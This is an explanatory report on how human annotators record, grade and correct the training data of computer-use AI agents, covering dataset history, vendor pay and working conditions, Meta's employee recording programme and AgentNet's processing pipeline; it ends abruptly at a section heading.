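# Human annotators and the training data of AI agents: how it is made, how it is checked and how it shapes behaviour

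## What is an agent trajectory, and why are people paid to produce one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions in software over many steps, for example to book a flight in a browser, reformat a spreadsheet or repair a program. Developers train agents partly on work they buy from people called annotators. Some annotators carry out tasks on a computer while a program records every step. Others grade an agent's attempts, repair them, or write the tasks on which agents practise. Companies called vendors recruit and manage annotators and sell their data to developers. All this work centres on the trajectory, which is the record of one attempt at a task.

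### One task, written out

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with the small office task of inserting a table with five rows and two columns on the slide called "Features". The recording below is invented, but it uses the set of actions defined in the paper.

| Step | What the screen shows | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The presentation, open at its first slide | click on the "Features" thumbnail |
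| 1 | The "Features" slide | click on the Insert menu |
| 2 | The open menu | click on "Table" |
| 3 | A dialog with one box for columns and one for rows | triple-click in the columns box |
| 4 | The number in the columns box, highlighted | write "2" |
| 5 | The columns box with a 2 in it | triple-click in the rows box |
| 6 | The number in the rows box, highlighted | write "5" |
| 7 | Both boxes filled in | click on OK |
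| 8 | The slide with an empty table, five rows by two columns | terminate, with status "success" |

Wang and colleagues write the whole record as (I, s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T, a_T), where I is the instruction, s_t is the state of the computer at step t, a_t is the action taken in that state, and T is the number of the last step, which is 8 in this example. The last action always declares the task finished, as a success or as a failure. Knowing when to declare this can be hard, and the failures that Wang and colleagues list for their own agents include runs that continued after the task was done and runs that stopped too early. When a person performs the task so that an agent can learn from it, the trajectory is called a demonstration.

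The observation is the information the model receives. It never covers the full state of the computer, which includes files, memory and windows hidden behind other windows. For Wang and colleagues, the observation is a screenshot. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, give their web agent a screenshot, the instruction, the ten previous actions, and the page's title and address. They avoid the accessibility tree, a text listing of everything on the page, because it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The environment is the software the agent works in, such as a browser, a desktop or a copy of a company's tools.

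Many developers also want each step to include a written thought that explains the action. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) defines a step as a thought, an action and the observation that follows. A screen recording doesn't contain these thoughts, so a person or a program has to add them.

### Learning by copying, and learning by trying

Supervised fine-tuning turns each of the nine steps into an exercise in prediction. The model receives the instruction and everything up to the present screen, and training adjusts it so that the recorded action becomes more probable. Researchers also call this behaviour cloning when the examples are demonstrations. For one trajectory, training drives down the following quantity, the loss:

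L = − Σ_t log p(a_t | I, s_0, a_0, …, s_t), summed over t = 0, 1, …, T

The term p(a_t | …) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if this probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. An action is a short piece of text, such as a click command with two coordinates, so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In practice, the history is shorter than the formula suggests. In a training example from Wang and colleagues, the task is to add a Wikipedia description to a document as a footnote. At the fifth step, the model gets the instruction, the three latest screenshots and one-line descriptions of the four earlier actions. Only the output for step five, a click on a search box, counts towards the loss.

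So the loss falls when the model does what the annotator did in the same situation. It doesn't measure whether the table ended up on the slide. Opening the dialog from the keyboard would work just as well, but a model that favours the keyboard has a higher loss because the recording shows the mouse. The formula also gives every step equal weight, even though a click on the wrong slide at step 0 ruins everything after it. The sum leaves out screens that the annotator never reached, which matters once an agent makes a first mistake and later ones compound it. *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in testing, where the share of recorded steps that a phone agent reproduces is an unreliable guide to how well it completes tasks.

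Reinforcement learning instead uses the outcomes of the agent's own attempts at a task. A grader (a test, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in better-scoring attempts more probable and those in worse ones less so. For the slide task, the grader could be a script that opens the saved file and counts the table's rows and columns, and any route that passes would get the same score. But a score gives the agent less to learn from than a demonstration does. It often comes only at the end, without showing which of fifty actions led to it, and an agent that never succeeds has no successful attempts to learn from. Developers therefore tend to start with imitation and add reinforcement learning afterwards. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a phone agent, describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on single steps, then reinforcement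 learning on whole tasks. In ByteDance's case, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 website tasks, from 83.7% to 88.2%. The agent already had most of that ability after fine-tuning, though by then the fine-tuning data included the better attempts of earlier versions of the agent as well as human work.

### Why the web does not supply trajectories

Language models learn to write from text that people had already put online for other reasons, but no comparably large body of data exists for learning to use a computer. Yu Su, a co-author of the web dataset Mind2Web, explains in *Computer Use* (2025) that internet data consists of "the polished outputs, not the messy work that produced them." A published paper omits the literature searches and abandoned experiments behind it, and a filed expense claim doesn't show which menus its author went through.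 Su points out that people pick up much of this office know-how by experience and never write it down.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), the first team to train a language model on browsing demonstrations, had a more basic reason to pay for them. In *WebGPT*, they wanted GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser, but a model trained on ordinary text did not know the format of the browser's commands. That obstacle has largely gone. Xiaomi's team had an existing commercial agent carry out a large part of its tasks and kept the successful runs as training data.

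Developers still pay people because other sources of data leave gaps. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent trained on both automated and human data, reports that automated runs lean towards tasks that current agents can already do and environments that are cheap to set up. Its developers buy human recordings of real work to cover the rest. ByteDance's team soon used up the public data, which included little for Chinese-language applications, and much of it listed actions without the reasoning behind them.

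One serious objection to the claim that the web lacks this material is that it holds millions of hours of video of people working on screen, including programming livestreams, editing sessions and recorded games. These videos lack a log of keystrokes and mouse movements, but Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a way to reconstruct one. The company trained a model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings with actions labelled by contractors, then used it to infer the actions in 11 million hours of video, about 275 hours for each hour of labelled recording. In the company's own tests, an agent trained on the inferred labels did better at mouse control and at operating interfaces than one trained on the contractors' data, but it improved more slowly at typing and at tasks that depend on words. The method greatly reduces the human labour needed for each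 hour of video, but it still depends on the contractors' data, and a livestream rarely comes with a statement of the task.

### What annotators make

The most obvious product is a demonstration, in which a person does the whole job and the recording is the data. The slide table above is an example. Annotators also make three other things.

In labelling, the agent attempts the task and a person judges the result, either step by step or as a whole. For example, the person might mark opening the dialog as right and typing 5 into the columns box as wrong. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge agents, uses such labels for 182 good and 164 bad actions, and for 139 successful and 133 failed trajectories. Its annotators mostly left out actions that were merely redundant, which do less harm and are harder to identify reliably. Annotators do more under the guidelines in *OSWorld-Pro*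 (2026). They first decide whether the task is valid enough to evaluate and whether its division into subgoals makes sense. They then record, for every step, what the agent was aiming at and what it completed.

Annotators also correct an agent's mistakes, which means supplying the right action as well as marking the wrong one. At Xiaomi, they replay a failed attempt, find the first key error, and enter the right action with a short reason. They can leave the later errors alone, since most of those follow from the first. Xiaomi argues that demonstrations over-represent correct actions in correct states, so a model trained on them gets little practice in noticing that something has gone wrong. At ByteDance, annotators make corrections during the attempt. The newest version of the agent proposes its next actions, and the annotator accepts one or overrides it with a better thought and action,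 so the data contains screens that this agent actually reaches. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the annotator replaces the first unsuitable token and the model continues from there. In a small controlled study, this cut the median annotation time by 52% compared with rewriting the answer by hand.

They also write tasks with graders. For the slide task, this would mean supplying a presentation file in a known condition, the instruction, and a script that checks the table. Nobody has to record a solution. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, provides a set-up and an evaluation script for each task in this way. One such task can yield any number of trajectories. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gathered attempts by 30 agents at 361 OSWorld tasks and used them as training data. Getting enough tasks is difficult. *RL Environments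 and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, notes that most tasks for reinforcement learning have to be built from scratch, whereas earlier training could draw on the whole internet. Experts now do much of this building, writing graders for work in their own fields.

### A short history of demonstration datasets

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) is the usual starting point for language models. Nakano and colleagues built a graphical version of the model's text browser so that people could use it easily, and collected about 6,000 demonstrations, nearly all on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Because they did not expect copying to take the model far beyond the demonstrators, they also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person chose the better of two answers by a model, and used most of them to train a second model to score answers. Their best system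 used a model trained on the demonstrations to write 64 answers to each question, and kept the one that the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

Two 2023 datasets were built on everyday websites and apps instead of the earlier purpose-built text browser. Mind2Web covered 137 websites with a few thousand tasks. Android in the Wild was far larger, with 715,000 phone trajectories, but these shared about 30,000 goals. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies the dataset as only partly curated by people. Large desktop collections followed in 2025 and 2026. The figures below come from Sun and colleagues for the phone datasets, Gupta and colleagues for the web and Wang and colleagues for the desktop.

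| Year | Dataset | Setting | Trajectories | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Android in the Wild | phone | 715,000 | 6.5 |
| 2023 | Mind2Web | web | 2,400 | 7.3 |
| 2024 | AndroidControl | phone | 15,000 | 5.5 |
| 2025 | AgentNet | desktop | 22,625 | 18.6 |
| 2025 | DigiData | phone | 152,000 | 9.2 |
| 2026 | MolmoWebMix, human part | web | 36,000 | 20.8 |

The average web demonstration has almost tripled in length in three years, while phone tasks have grown much less. Some of the growth comes from buyers' requirements. For AgentNet, the dataset released with *OPENCUA*, annotators had to choose tasks of more than 15 steps, and reviewers rejected anything under five. Length also depends on whether the software merges a run of keystrokes into one action or counts it as dozens.

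The demonstrations are still brief. VideoCUA, the video collection in *CUA-Suite*, contains about 55 hours of experts working in 87 desktop applications. It covers roughly 10,000 tasks, so the average is about 20 seconds per task.

Public datasets also contain only part of what developers use. Wang and colleagues trained two of their models on 41,428 trajectories and released a little over half that number, and the companies behind the strongest agents disclose far less. Human work is often no longer the larger share of the open collections. Gupta and colleagues mix their 36,000 human trajectories with more than 100,000 synthetic ones, produced by models or programs. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) describes a dataset of 93,000 desktop trajectories, all synthetic. A single model wrote the tasks, checked that they were feasible and carried them out.

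## Who does the work, and under what conditions?

The people who produce training data for agents range from contractors paid $16 an hour to doctors paid $250, and in 2026 they came to include thousands of Meta's own staff. Developers disclose little about them, so most of the detail comes from journalists. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge. Longreads has a short English summary, and 凤凰网 published the feature in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Many of these workers write or grade chatbot answers and have never recorded an agent trajectory, but the same vendors supply both kinds of data.

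### Who does which job

Crowdworkers do short, simple jobs that a platform gives to whoever is available. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that early in the AI boom, vendors such as Scale AI hired contractors in poorer countries for basic labelling. Some of the work is still like this. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former online tutor, plays one-minute conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marks to the millisecond when each speaker starts and stops.

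Other jobs, such as correcting ByteDance's newest agent while it runs, need closer contact with the developer. The developer can train contractors for these itself instead of ordering finished data.

For larger orders, a vendor supplies the whole team, including managers and reviewers. Turing's *Delivering 35,000+ agent trajectories to train and align a frontier AI assistant* describes a project the vendor ran for an unnamed laboratory. Turing gave each worker an invented identity, with an occupation, a family, a place to live and online habits, and written files that set the character's tone and vocabulary. The worker then stayed in character while directing an agent through everyday tasks on live services. Team leaders reviewed every trajectory, a program and a model judge scored it, and senior staff checked a fifth of the work by hand. Turing reports "substantial gains" for the client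 on public benchmarks but gives no figures, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes how vendors hire bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for work that a layperson couldn't judge. Some of these professionals write rubrics, the lists of criteria by which a grader scores an attempt. Others build simulated workplaces. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team gets its own email, calendar and chat accounts and acts out the work of a real team in its profession. The team produces a hundred or more files about one piece of business, such as a fictional mining company's decision whether to move into data centres. One worker told Dzieza about spending 16-hour days on such files. Another team then uses the files to write tasks that a model working inside the imaginary company will fail.

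Meta has also used its own employees. It recorded some of them doing their ordinary work and moved around 6,500 people into a unit that produces training data, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. The transfers were mandatory. The Free Press Journal, citing Wired, reports that the work is mostly writing puzzles and coding problems. In a leaked recording, Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta considered its engineers significantly more intelligent than outside contractors.

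### Vendors, pay and customers

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment company that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology firms. They changed course when AI developers kept asking them for professionals who could produce training data. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, which implies a valuation of about $29 billion. Other vendors include Snorkel AI, Invisible and Micro1.

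The workforces of Mercor and Scale AI are hard to compare. Mercor counts about 30,000 professionals active on its platform each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that figure may include anyone who has signed up.

Pay varies more than tenfold. Most of the rates below come from AI Productivity, a secondary source. The figure for Surge comes from *Feeding the machine*, an account of the data industry.

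| Work | Reported pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist helping to build healthcare tools | up to $250 | AI Productivity |
| Poet working on emotional expression | $150 | AI Productivity |
| Copywriter, as advertised | from $45 | Dzieza |
| Social media marketer captioning videos | $45 | AI Productivity |
| Worker on Surge's DataAnnotation platform | about $30 | *Feeding the machine* |
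| Labeller on Mercor's projects for Meta | $21, then $16 from late 2025 | AI Productivity |

Mercor's total pay to contractors has grown quickly. AI Productivity put it at more than $1.5 million a day for over 30,000 contractors. A later Bloomberg figure, quoted in Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, was above $2 million, and the New York Times reported in August 2026 that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. Average pay per contractor has therefore risen from roughly $50 to $133 a day. At $45 an hour, even $133 covers only about three hours' work, which suggests that most contractors work part-time or get far less work than the advertised rates imply.

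Mercor's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. American vendors also sell to Chinese laboratories, although the evidence is uneven. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises investigations by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. This estimate covers all kinds of data labelling. It is also third-hand, from two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

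ChinaTalk named nine vendors, among them Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, but did not establish that all nine sold environments for reinforcement learning. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Mercor has also published a guide to training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. By Mercor's figures, the model's success rate at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29% on a separate test of 480 tasks. The guide is weak evidence that Alibaba bought anything from Mercor, because it doesn't mention a purchase and anyone can download and train many Qwen models. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these purchases did much to improve their models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data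 Grows* cites two people with knowledge of Mercor's plans, who said that the company will open an office in Asia next year and seek Chinese developers as clients.

### From an AI interview to a cancelled project

Katya, a pseudonym for one of the workers Dzieza interviewed, had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer, until AI took over much of that work. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The link led to a Mercor page with instructions to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI called Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, when she was still unemployed, Mercor sent her an invitation and she did the interview. Melvin, which had a male voice and no face, asked detailed questions about her CV.

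The job offer arrived weeks later. Katya had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, the ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. The managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the data was for.

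Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and several days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

Mercor soon offered her another project, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract, at half past six on a Sunday evening. This time there was too little work. Managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone on the channel rushed to claim them. A later project closely resembled her original one, but she now also had to find questions that the model got wrong, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less.

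Almost everyone Dzieza spoke to described a similar pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. A cancellation in late 2025 affected far more people than Katya's did. Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people, and offered a replacement at the $16 rate. Futurism's *Short Changed* attributes the news to Business Insider. According to AI Productivity, Mercor justified the change by saying that the new project had steadier work and allowed more hours.

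The monitoring software, called Insightful, records working time to the second and tracks what contractors do on their computers. The vendor may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive, and if a contractor stops typing for a few minutes, a message appears asking whether they are still working. Vendors defend the software as a way to keep accurate timesheets and to catch contractors who secretly use AI. The contracts also forbid workers who discover who the client is from telling anyone, including colleagues on the same project.

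### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Vendors pay people to perform tasks while being recorded. In April 2026 Meta instead set out to record its US employees at their normal work, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), according to a Reuters report based on internal memos (republished by Geo News, 2026). The software logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots for context. In one memo, a research scientist wrote that Meta's models still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work." A Meta spokesman promised that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance.

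Like livestreams, such recordings come without a task description, but they can include interruptions, changes of plan and half-finished jobs that a paid demonstrator would leave out.

Employees immediately asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The approved sites included Gmail, and Bosworth advised anyone worried not to check personal email at work. When employees asked about a privacy review, he said the project had completed one of "the usual kind". Staff disputed the company's handling of this question in a petition against MCI, a copy of which reasonableklout posted in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. European employees were exempt because privacy and labour laws there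 prevent this kind of tracking.

*Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that Meta stop collecting computer-use data from employees, contract workers and interns to train AI. It cited concerns about privacy, consent and trust, and noted that the company had once stored users' passwords in plain text. Some employees also feared that they were training their replacements. In the week of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people. By May, staff were distributing flyers that called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". Reuters, in a report carried by Allwork.Space (2026), described this as the most visible sign yet of a labour movement at the company.

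In June, with more than 1,500 signatures on the petition, Meta let employees switch off the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Stephane Kasriel, the executive who announced the change, also acknowledged that the software had been draining laptop batteries and using large amounts of data on home internet connections, TechCentral.ie reports.

Later that month, a Meta engineer discovered that staff across the company could open data collected through MCI. The data included private conversations, transcripts and performance information, and one employee said it also included personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta paused the programme on 22 June. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that a mistake in access permissions, not an outside attack, exposed the data, and that a spokeswoman said the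 company had no indication of improper access by employees.

By September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended. Meta said that it had not cancelled MCI permanently, and that taking part would be optional if it returned. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which draws on Business Insider, reports that the company has not explained what it did with the two months of recordings or whether it trained any model on them.

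### Do these conditions affect the data?

Some effects are known, but only from individual accounts. A retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor cut the time allowed for each of her tasks from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She responded by switching off Insightful and asking chatbots to help her write the tasks, against the vendor's rules. A television writer, identified as Chris, also switched it off, but so that he could read instructions and finish slow tasks unpaid. He did this because he had seen people mention in the channel that a task had run over, and by the next day those people had disappeared.

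Chris's response may not make any single task worse, but it makes the timesheets wrong, and a vendor that relies on them will underestimate how long the work takes. If it then sets the next time limit too low, honest workers have to rush or hide hours too. His account also suggests how a vendor can fail to hear about problems with its tasks. A task often runs over because its instructions are unclear or its software is broken, and workers who fear dismissal have a reason not to report that.

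Low pay is the most common explanation for bad data. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, blamed minimal pay and workers without relevant backgrounds for the mislabelled data he had received from vendors in earlier jobs at Google, Twitter and Facebook, according to *Feeding the machine*. Chen has relevant experience, but his company also charges for better-paid workers. Surge, like Scale AI, faces a lawsuit in California over unpaid wages and the classification of its workers as contractors. Higher pay doesn't guarantee careful work, either. The engineers whom Meta moved into data work earn far more than most contractors, yet one told Wired that most people there found the job "soul-crushing". Neither Chen's account nor the complaints at Meta include error rates, so they don't show how much pay or morale affects the quality of the data.

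How annotators are paid could matter too. Payment per task rewards speed, so annotators have a reason to choose easy tasks and skip the checks that a careful office worker would make. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but a strict time limit largely restores it. Monitoring could affect trajectories more directly. A program that counts keystrokes registers a person as idle while they read a long document, so they may scroll or click to avoid a warning. A model trained by imitation would learn those clicks along with the useful ones. This is plausible, but the accounts of Insightful don't show that it has happened.

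Turnover and secrecy probably make the work less consistent. When a vendor replaces people during a project, the newcomers have to learn conventions that their predecessors had worked out. An annotator who doesn't know what the data is for has little basis for deciding cases that the instructions don't cover. The former tutor who times pauses in conversation can only guess that he is helping an AI to speak more naturally. Secrecy protects the client's plans, but a laboratory could reduce the damage by explaining the purpose of a task without giving its own name.

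Recording people at their normal work avoids some of these pressures, since nobody pays them per recording, but it produces a selective sample. MCI left out European staff, covered only listed apps and had a pause button so that employees could keep sensitive tasks out. An agent trained on such data would get fewer examples of the work in which mistakes with private information are most likely. If Meta makes the programme optional, the sample will shrink further, to people who don't mind being watched.

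### Consent, confidential files and breaches

A contractor who installs monitoring software usually agrees to it because the job requires it. Katya signed at once because she needed the money. Meta's employees couldn't refuse without giving up their work laptops. European data-protection law treats employees' consent with suspicion because employers have so much power over them. People who are recorded without having agreed to it have even less say. Someone who emails a recorded employee doesn't know that the message may end up in a training set, and a promise to use the data only for training doesn't help them.

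RTÉ reported that OpenAI has asked contractors, through the vendor Handshake AI, to upload real documents, presentations, spreadsheets and code from their past and current jobs. Such files show more accurately than invented ones how offices work, but they often belong to an employer or contain a client's secrets, and the contractor may have no right to share them. TechCrunch found Mercor looking for start-up founders and technical chiefs who could authorise access to their company's code, and Mercor said that a few had agreed. Even with that permission, customers whose details appear in the code or its test data might object.

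Developers can avoid some of these risks by keeping real people's information out of the recordings. Turing's workers used invented identities on isolated cloud computers, and the company says it removed personal details from conversation histories as the sessions ran. However, invented identities lack real inboxes with years of old messages and half-remembered arrangements, which are part of what makes office work difficult.

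Properly collected data can still leak. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor through open-source software. They compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used credentials stolen there to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used library for connecting programs to AI models. ajing (2026), who reconstructed the attack, reports that these versions were online for only about 40 minutes. Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote afterwards that training data from every major laboratory was now available to China, but his post was a reaction to the news, not the result of an investigation.

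The worry is that one vendor holds material from several competing laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* presents expert datasets as a large part of the American lead in AI, a lead that a theft could reduce. But secrecy never fully protected that lead. According to Forbes, vendors also offer standardised datasets to more than one buyer, and Chinese laboratories can use them to spend less time testing their own training methods.

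## How does a recorded session become training data?

When an annotator finishes a task such as the slide table, the recording program has a video of the screen and a log of every mouse movement and key press. Software then converts these into the sequence of screens and actions used for supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues describe each stage of this conversion for AgentNet, their desktop dataset.

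### Choosing and recording a task

Wang and colleagues let AgentNet's annotators choose their own tasks within a list of about 200 popular applications and websites, because people know different professional programs. They capped the number of tasks for each application. Annotators who ran out of ideas could follow YouTube tutorials.

The 634 annotators were students, crowdworkers from the platform Prolific and employees of four annotation companies. The 294 Prolific workers supplied only about 5% of the accepted recordings, while 30 people at one company supplied about a fifth.

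The recording program, AgentNet Tool, runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It saves the screen video, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. During annotation, the tool uses the tree to look up which element lies under a click and show its name, but the finished agent never receives the tree.

The annotator then reviews the session. The tool lists each action with a description and a short video clip, and the annotator can correct the list, add an instruction that describes the goal, and decide whether to upload the result. Until then, everything stays on the annotator's computer. Earlier projects asked for demonstrations without mistakes, but Wang and colleagues dropped this rule because they wanted to train agents on examples of mistakes being corrected. After the upload, their staff check and grade each task.

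The recordings took six months and cost about $20,000. At the reported speed of ten tasks an hour, the 22,000 tasks would take 2,200 hours, so the cost was about $9 an hour. Moonshot AI annotated the 5,000 Ubuntu tasks. If it paid for those separately, the other tasks cost about $12 an hour, which is still below the lowest rate reported for Mercor's contractors.

### From thousands of events to a few actions

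A typical task produces thousands of input events, mostly tiny mouse movements. AgentNet Tool reduces them with fixed rules. It keeps only the start and end of a mouse movement and treats the movement as preparation for the click or drag that follows. It merges scroll wheel turns in one direction into a single scroll, consecutive key presses into a string of text, and each key combination, such as Ctrl+C, into one "hotkey" action.

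The log below continues the invented recording of the slide task, from the moment when the Insert menu is open.

| Time in seconds | Raw events | What the person is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 12.40–13.05 | 58 mouse movements | moving from "Insert" down to "Table" |
| 13.21–13.29 | button down, button up | clicking |
| 14.10–14.72 | 49 mouse movements | moving to the columns box |
| 14.90–15.35 | button down and up, three times | selecting the number in the box |
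| 15.80–15.88 | "2" key down, key up | typing |

The rules turn these 117 events into three actions, and the program pairs each action with a frame from the video. Coordinates are fractions of the screen's width and height.

| Screen | Action |
|---|---|
| Frame from just before 12.40: the menu is open and the pointer is still on "Insert" | click(x=0.31, y=0.42) |
| Frame from just before 14.10: the dialog is open and the pointer is where "Table" was | tripleClick(x=0.52, y=0.47) |
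| Frame from just before 15.80: the number in the columns box is highlighted | write("2") |

After the last action, the program adds a final frame and the action that declares the task finished. The resulting pairs of frames and actions omit the pointer's path and how long the person hesitated over the menu, which are among the few clues in a recording to what the person was thinking.

### Which screen belongs to which action

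To choose the frame to pair with a click, Wang and colleagues go back to the start of the mouse movement and then search backwards for the last visibly different frame. They do not use the frame at the instant of the click because the pointer is already on the button. A model trained on such frames could reproduce every click by finding the pointer, without reading the screen or the instruction. That would fail once the agent worked alone, because its pointer stays wherever the previous action left it. The problem would affect much of the data, since clicks make up around 60% of the actions in AgentNet.

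Going back too far causes the opposite error. A practised user may start moving the pointer towards the columns box before the dialog has appeared. The frame from before that movement would show only the menu, and the model would learn to click on an element that isn't in the frame.

*UI-Mate* describes repairs for both errors. If the pointer or a highlighted button reveals the target, the program uses an earlier frame, and if the screen has not finished loading, it uses a later one. If no saved frame is suitable, it searches the original video within a limited time span. The developers check the repaired frames again and discard a trajectory only if it can't be repaired or the annotation tool appears in the picture. They prefer repair because human recordings are expensive.

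Gupta and colleagues try to prevent the problem during recording. Their Chrome extension takes screenshots as the worker browses, but it sometimes misses one. They tell workers to wait after each action until the page has loaded and the screenshot has been taken, or to take one by hand. The extension warns anyone who goes too fast. This makes the screenshots cleaner, but workers no longer browse at their natural pace.

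### Why the actions are not enough

Wang and colleagues found that screens and actions alone make poor training data. A model fine-tuned directly on about 27,000 trajectories completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld. One likely reason is that a click reveals little about its purpose. The click on the Insert menu would be the same whether the person wanted a table, a picture or a chart. A written thought can record that purpose, what has been done so far, and whether the last click had any effect.

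In AgentNet, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not the annotators, writes these thoughts. This costs an average of 60 cents a task, compared with about 90 cents for the human recording. Wang and colleagues use the model in three roles.

The generator is a model that writes a thought for each step, giving the reason for the action. It receives the goal, the earlier actions, the screenshots and the code of the recorded action, along with a red marker where the person clicked and an enlarged image of that area. The generator is therefore shown the person's action, which the choice of frame hides from the agent.

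The reflector compares the screens before and after each action and checks that the action, its code and the written thought agree. If the step was right, it describes what changed. If the step was wrong or redundant, it explains why, and the step is no longer used as an example to imitate.

The summarizer model rewrites vague instructions to match what the person did, so even the wording of the task sometimes comes from the model. It also scores the trajectory for efficiency, difficulty and agreement with the goal.

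Suppose the annotator typed 5 into the columns box by mistake and then corrected it. The loss now includes the thought r_t and a mask m_t, which is 0 for a faulty step and 1 for any other:

L = − Σ_t m_t log p(r_t, a_t | I, history, s_t)

The mistake adds nothing to the loss, so training does not make it more probable. It remains in the history of the next step, and the thought for that step can be that the columns box holds the wrong number. The agent thus learns to correct the error. If the reflector misses a mistake, however, the agent learns to imitate it, along with a plausible reason for it.

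### What the added reasoning contributes

With the full method, a model trained on about the same number of trajectories reached 18.5% on OSWorld, about four times the 4.4% of the first attempt. The gain can't be attributed to the written reasoning alone, because Wang and colleagues describe the full method as also changing how the history is presented and the mixture of training data.

They also ran a narrower test on 17,000 trajectories with the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The model completed 11.5% of the tasks with the short reasoning used by an earlier agent, Aguvis, and 15.3% with the longer reflective reasoning. Both versions included written reasoning, so the test doesn't show how much reasoning helps compared with none.

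The difference of 3.8 percentage points equals about 14 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Three runs of another of their models, under the same 15-step limit, scored 23.1%, 23.9% and 26.2%. The improvement is only slightly larger than the 3.1-point range of those runs.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from better error correction, and one of their agent's recorded runs fits this idea. Asked to install a browser extension from the desktop, the agent reached the right settings page but overlooked the switch it needed. It went to the Chrome Web Store and a sign-in page, decided that signing in was unnecessary, and went back. A single run can't show that error correction caused the gain, and the longer reasoning also contains more planning and description, either of which could help.

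AgentNet stores each step in three forms: a one-sentence description of the action, that description preceded by a thought, and both preceded by a description of the screen. In a further test, Wang and colleagues trained on all three forms, then compared them at test time by varying which one the agent wrote as it worked.

| Trained on | Written at test time | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All three forms | action only | 16.9% |
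| All three forms | thought and action | 18.5% |
| All three forms | screen description, thought and action | 17.6% |
| Thought and action only | thought and action | 13.1% |

Writing the thoughts out when the model is used added only 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs, so much of the benefit seems to come from having trained on the reasoning. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier studies found that agents did better without writing thoughts at test time, which they attribute to the lower quality of the thoughts in those studies. Descriptions of the screen may hurt performance because they mention many things that have nothing to do with the task. The mixture of forms mattered more, since training on thoughts and actions alone lowered the score by 5.4 points.

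### Models that write reasons for known actions

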